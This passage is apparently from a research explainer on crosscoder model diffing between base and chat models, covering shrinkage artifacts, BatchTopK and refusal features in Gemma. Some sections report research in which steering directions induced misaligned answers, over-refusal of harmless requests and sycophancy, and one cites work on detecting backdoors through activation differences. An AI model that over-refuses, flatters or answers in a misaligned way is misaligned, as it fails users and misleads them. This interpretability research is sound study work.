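$$\hat{x}_{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base} \qquad \hat{x}_{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

If a feature is no use for reconstructing the base model, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. The relative length of the two directions gives a score:

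$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert)}\right)$$

The score is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one with equally long directions and 1 for one that only the chat model uses. Minder and colleagues call features base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9. A crosscoder could represent the poison request like this:

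| Feature | Value | Base direction | Chat direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Request for instructions | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Declining | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Multiplying the values by the directions gives $(4, 2, 0)$ for the base model and $(4, 2, 3)$ for the chat model, so both reconstructions are exact and the new signal has its own entry. If the base model's activation had been $(4, 2, 1)$, with a weak version of the signal already present, the base direction of "declining" would be a third as long as the chat direction. Its score would be 0.83, which would correctly suggest that tuning had strengthened an existing signal.

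### Why shared concepts can look new

Minder and colleagues found that the usual training penalty makes these scores unreliable. The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which charges for the size of each feature's contribution to the two models:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\,(\lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert)$$

This can erase a weak base direction completely, which they call complete shrinkage. In the example with the activation $(4, 2, 1)$, the true size of the declining signal is 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. If a feature contributes $t$ to a signal of true size $c$, the squared error plus the penalty is

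$$(c - t)^2 + \lambda t$$

The contribution that minimizes the loss is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the chat contribution falls from 3 to 2 and the base contribution from 1 to 0. The score rises from 0.83 to 1, so a signal that existed before tuning looks new.

The other fault, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models ("latent" is another word for "feature"). The crosscoder can represent the concept as one shared feature or as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together. If each feature has a value of 3 and directions of length 1, the penalty is $3\lambda \times (1 + 1) = 6\lambda$ for the shared feature and $3\lambda + 3\lambda = 6\lambda$ for the pair. The reconstructions are also the same, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

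To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations $x_{base}$ across many tokens $i$:

$$\beta_{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(i)\, d^{chat} - x_{base}(i) \rVert^2$$

They do the same with the chat model's activations and divide the results, $\nu = \beta_{base}/\beta_{chat}$. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept at the tokens where the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has the concept as strongly as the chat model. For example, if a feature is active on 100 tokens, and the base model has the concept as strongly as the chat model on 70 of them but lacks it on the other 30, the ratio is 0.7.

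Repeating the calculation on separate parts of the activations shows which fault occurred. In complete shrinkage, the missing concept is still in the base model's reconstruction error, while in latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction because other features represent it.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely prevents both faults. It keeps the strongest contributions across a batch of text, up to an average of $k$ features per token. It doesn't penalize their size, so it doesn't push useful base directions towards zero. It also discourages decoupled pairs, because each pair takes up two of the limited places instead of the one a shared feature would need.

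### How many features are specific to the chat model

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders of both types on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and learned from the models' layer 13 activations on a mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. They also compared two pairs of Llama models. "False" in the table means that a feature scored as chat-only but had a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

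| Model pair | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

Changing the penalty reduced the number of apparently new features in Gemma from over 3,000 to 134, about 0.2% of the dictionary. This supports the view that chat tuning mostly reuses what the base model has, but 134 probably undercounts what is specific to the chat model. Of the 3,176 highest-scoring features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had error and reconstruction ratios both below 0.2, and 979 had both below 0.4, so the count depends heavily on the cutoff.

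Crosscoders also favour shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training will favour it over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, shows in simulations that this competition matters when a dictionary has too few features to represent every concept. Model-specific features then have to be active often to be included, and many combine unrelated topics. The dictionary could easily miss a rare concept that chat tuning added, such as a particular kind of crime.

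The BatchTopK crosscoder found only 5 base-only features in Gemma, compared with 62,373 shared ones. This suggests that chat tuning removed very few concepts altogether, which makes it more likely that moral features persist. But Gemma's chat activations are larger than its base activations, which pushes all the scores towards the chat end and makes base-only features rarer.

A shared feature doesn't necessarily have the same direction in both models. About 61% of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and the other 39% had directions that were less alike. A base dictionary has only one direction for each feature, so it could be less accurate at finding those 39% in the chat model, even if the concepts persisted.

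### Refusal features that appear only in the chat model

Several of the chat-only features in Gemma concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with a value of 76 on a question about how to build a bomb and 0 on a statement of dislike for French people. Another responds to stereotypes about race, gender and nationality, with values of 0 on the bomb question and 48 on the statement about French people. Two broader features respond to harmful content and to sensitive topics in general.

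A fifth feature is active after Gemma has refused. It responds both when Gemma declines to insult Swiss people and when it declines to say where Paris is, so the feature seems to represent the refusal itself rather than harm.

To test whether the first two features affect the model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues strengthened each one while the chat model processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions feature, the model declined to give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned the knowledge, equipment and safety precautions needed. With the stereotype feature, it began by warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss making cheese. The test used only one prompt, and the stereotype feature had to be set to five times its highest observed value to work well.

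The topic-specific refusals resemble those that Lee, Breck and Arditi produced by strengthening base-dictionary features for scams, disease and sexual content. The base features respond to the topic in ordinary text, whereas the chat-only features seem to respond to the topic and the situation together, such as a user asking for something dangerous. The base features could be inputs to the chat-only ones. To test this, researchers could weaken a base feature for explosives and measure whether the harmful-instructions feature changes.

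Many of the other chat-only features have little to do with morality. They respond to requests for a summary, jokes, missing information, questions about Gemma's own feelings and the length of answer the user wants. One detects false statements, and has a value of 48 when the user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 when the user puts it in Paris. Chat tuning therefore seems to have added features for managing a conversation, including refusal.

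About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template tokens, so the count is sensitive to the input format. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, an earlier comparison of the same two Gemma models, did not use the official template because that template often breaks the base model. Its crosscoder had 16,384 features, of which 265 were chat-only. Minder and colleagues found signs of complete shrinkage and latent decoupling in that crosscoder too. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain why it had fewer chat-only features than their own L1 crosscoder.

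### How much behaviour the features explain

A small number of new features could still be responsible for most of what changed. To test this, Minder and colleagues put the base model's layer-13 activations into the chat model and ran its remaining layers to predict the next token. They compared these predictions with the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Then they added features from the crosscoder and recorded how much of the divergence this removed.

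Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. These early tokens matter most for refusal, and the gap there was more than three times the average over the reply. The researchers then compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%.

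Chat-specific features seem to influence the next token substantially at the opening of a reply, though Lieberum and colleagues' guess that they have little influence may be true on average. At the opening, 1,588 features, about 2% of those in the crosscoder, account for half of the measured difference. Most of them score below 0.9, however, so this half combines the effects of apparently new features and features that tuning strengthened.

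Using the chat model's activations on the chat template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as using the 1,588 features, or slightly better. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the base model doesn't know what the template means. A base model that had learned only the conversation format, with no safety training, would be a useful comparison.

The crosscoder's features, old and new, still miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than its features did.

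### Dictionaries of activation differences

A simpler approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary dictionary on the result. In the notation of *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares this method with crosscoders, the input and reconstruction are

$$\Delta a = a_{ft} - a_{base} \qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = W_{dec}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\Delta a + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

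where $a_{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation. Whatever is identical in the two models cancels out, so shared concepts no longer compete for places in the dictionary.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained such a dictionary on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. It closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and its error term closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the activation, still closed 82%. The behavioural difference between the two models therefore seems fairly compact, even though the crosscoder didn't capture it well.

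But this method records changes without showing where they came from. In the poison example, the difference is $(0, 0, 3)$ whether the third axis is new or a direction that the base model already used for warnings in chemistry textbooks. In the second case, the change would be feature drift.

Dumas and colleagues also looked for the changes by applying a dictionary trained on the base model to the chat model, then using latent scaling to pick out the features that seemed specific to chat. They couldn't interpret these features. This is a problem for the reuse account, because if tuning had put old, recognisable concepts to new uses, the selected features should have made sense.

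Dumas and colleagues say the failure may be due to interference from template tokens, or to a base dictionary that was too small or undertrained. Another possible explanation is that they didn't select features by their effect on behaviour, which is how OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Still, the result comes from the same model in which Galichin and colleagues found drifting refusal features, which they didn't interpret.

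### Steering a model from before fine-tuning

Researchers can also test whether a feature is new by adding its direction to the earlier model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did this with models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. An extra training term makes their crosscoder's non-shared features predict the difference between the two models' activations. With it, they found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in no more than half.

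Two features stood out in chat models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, one that increased misaligned answers and one that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal direction made both the fine-tuned model and the original model, before fine-tuning, decline harmless requests. Adding the misalignment direction made the original model give misaligned answers that it normally wouldn't. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability for misalignment was already present before fine-tuning but normally inactive.

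They call the predecessor a base model, but for the Llama models it had already been chat-tuned. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the base model's concepts developed into the chat model's.

Success in the steering test also doesn't prove that the earlier model already had the concept. Kassem and colleagues used the test on a model trained to believe that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when they added the feature's direction. The original model seems unlikely to have had an inactive version of this false belief, so a direction learned from the fine-tuned model can evidently add new information.

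Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The non-shared features all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra training term hadn't created a false difference. The failures of ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders still matter for the Gemma results, because they show that a crosscoder can miss a small change that has a large effect on behaviour. For instance, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only features after further training on medicine or reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the training added nothing.

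### Refusal and political values in unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so that features in that part can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. In simulations, this found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

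Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Changing the feature's strength switched this behaviour on or off. Comparing Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct revealed features in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and in Llama for American exceptionalism.

These results show that a crosscoder can identify differences between models in their refusal rules and political values. But a feature missing from another company's model didn't necessarily come from chat tuning. Qwen's political features could come from its pretraining text, and finding out would require comparing the chat model with Qwen's own base model.

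Jiralerspong and Bricken also found features that Llama and Qwen share. They took a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) from Llama, translated it through these shared features and added it to Qwen, which became sycophantic in much the same way. If two unrelated models can share features for a trait like this, it is less surprising that a base model and its chat version share most of their features.

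### Whether "chat-only" means new

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. This is because each feature has one value for both models. Suppose a "caution" feature is active before warnings in both models, but only the chat model also activates it at the end of a dangerous request. A shared feature active at that point would wrongly add caution to the base model's reconstruction. The crosscoder therefore needs a separate chat-only feature for the new situation, even though the base model already has the same direction.

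Latent scaling wouldn't correct this, because the base activation at the end of the request lacks the caution signal. The ratio would be close to 0, so the feature would appear specific to the chat model. Feature drift can therefore produce features that look like evidence against drift.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest this happened with refusal. In their comparisons of Claude models, features exclusive to the base model often resembled those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Both models might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's version could also include information from the user's prompt. When they simulated two models that used the same concepts on different occasions, the crosscoder represented those concepts as separate exclusive features.

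In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them at different times.

This doesn't explain the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder as easily. None had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only feature, so they aren't simply copies of those features.

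They could still be new combinations of old concepts. If a chat-only direction were the sum of four old directions of equal length at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each would be only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.5$$

A feature made entirely from old concepts would not closely match any of them. The harmful-instructions feature could be such a combination of concepts for danger, requests and the end of a user's turn, much like the general feature for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

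Rebuilding each of the 134 directions from a small number of base-model directions would show how well this explanation accounts for them. If five or ten base features gave a close fit, and those features responded to danger or wrongdoing in ordinary documents, the chat model would have a new refusal feature built from moral concepts the base model already had. If the fit was poor, tuning might have added a new direction, or the base dictionary might lack the necessary features. A larger base dictionary, trained partly on conversations, would help distinguish these possibilities.
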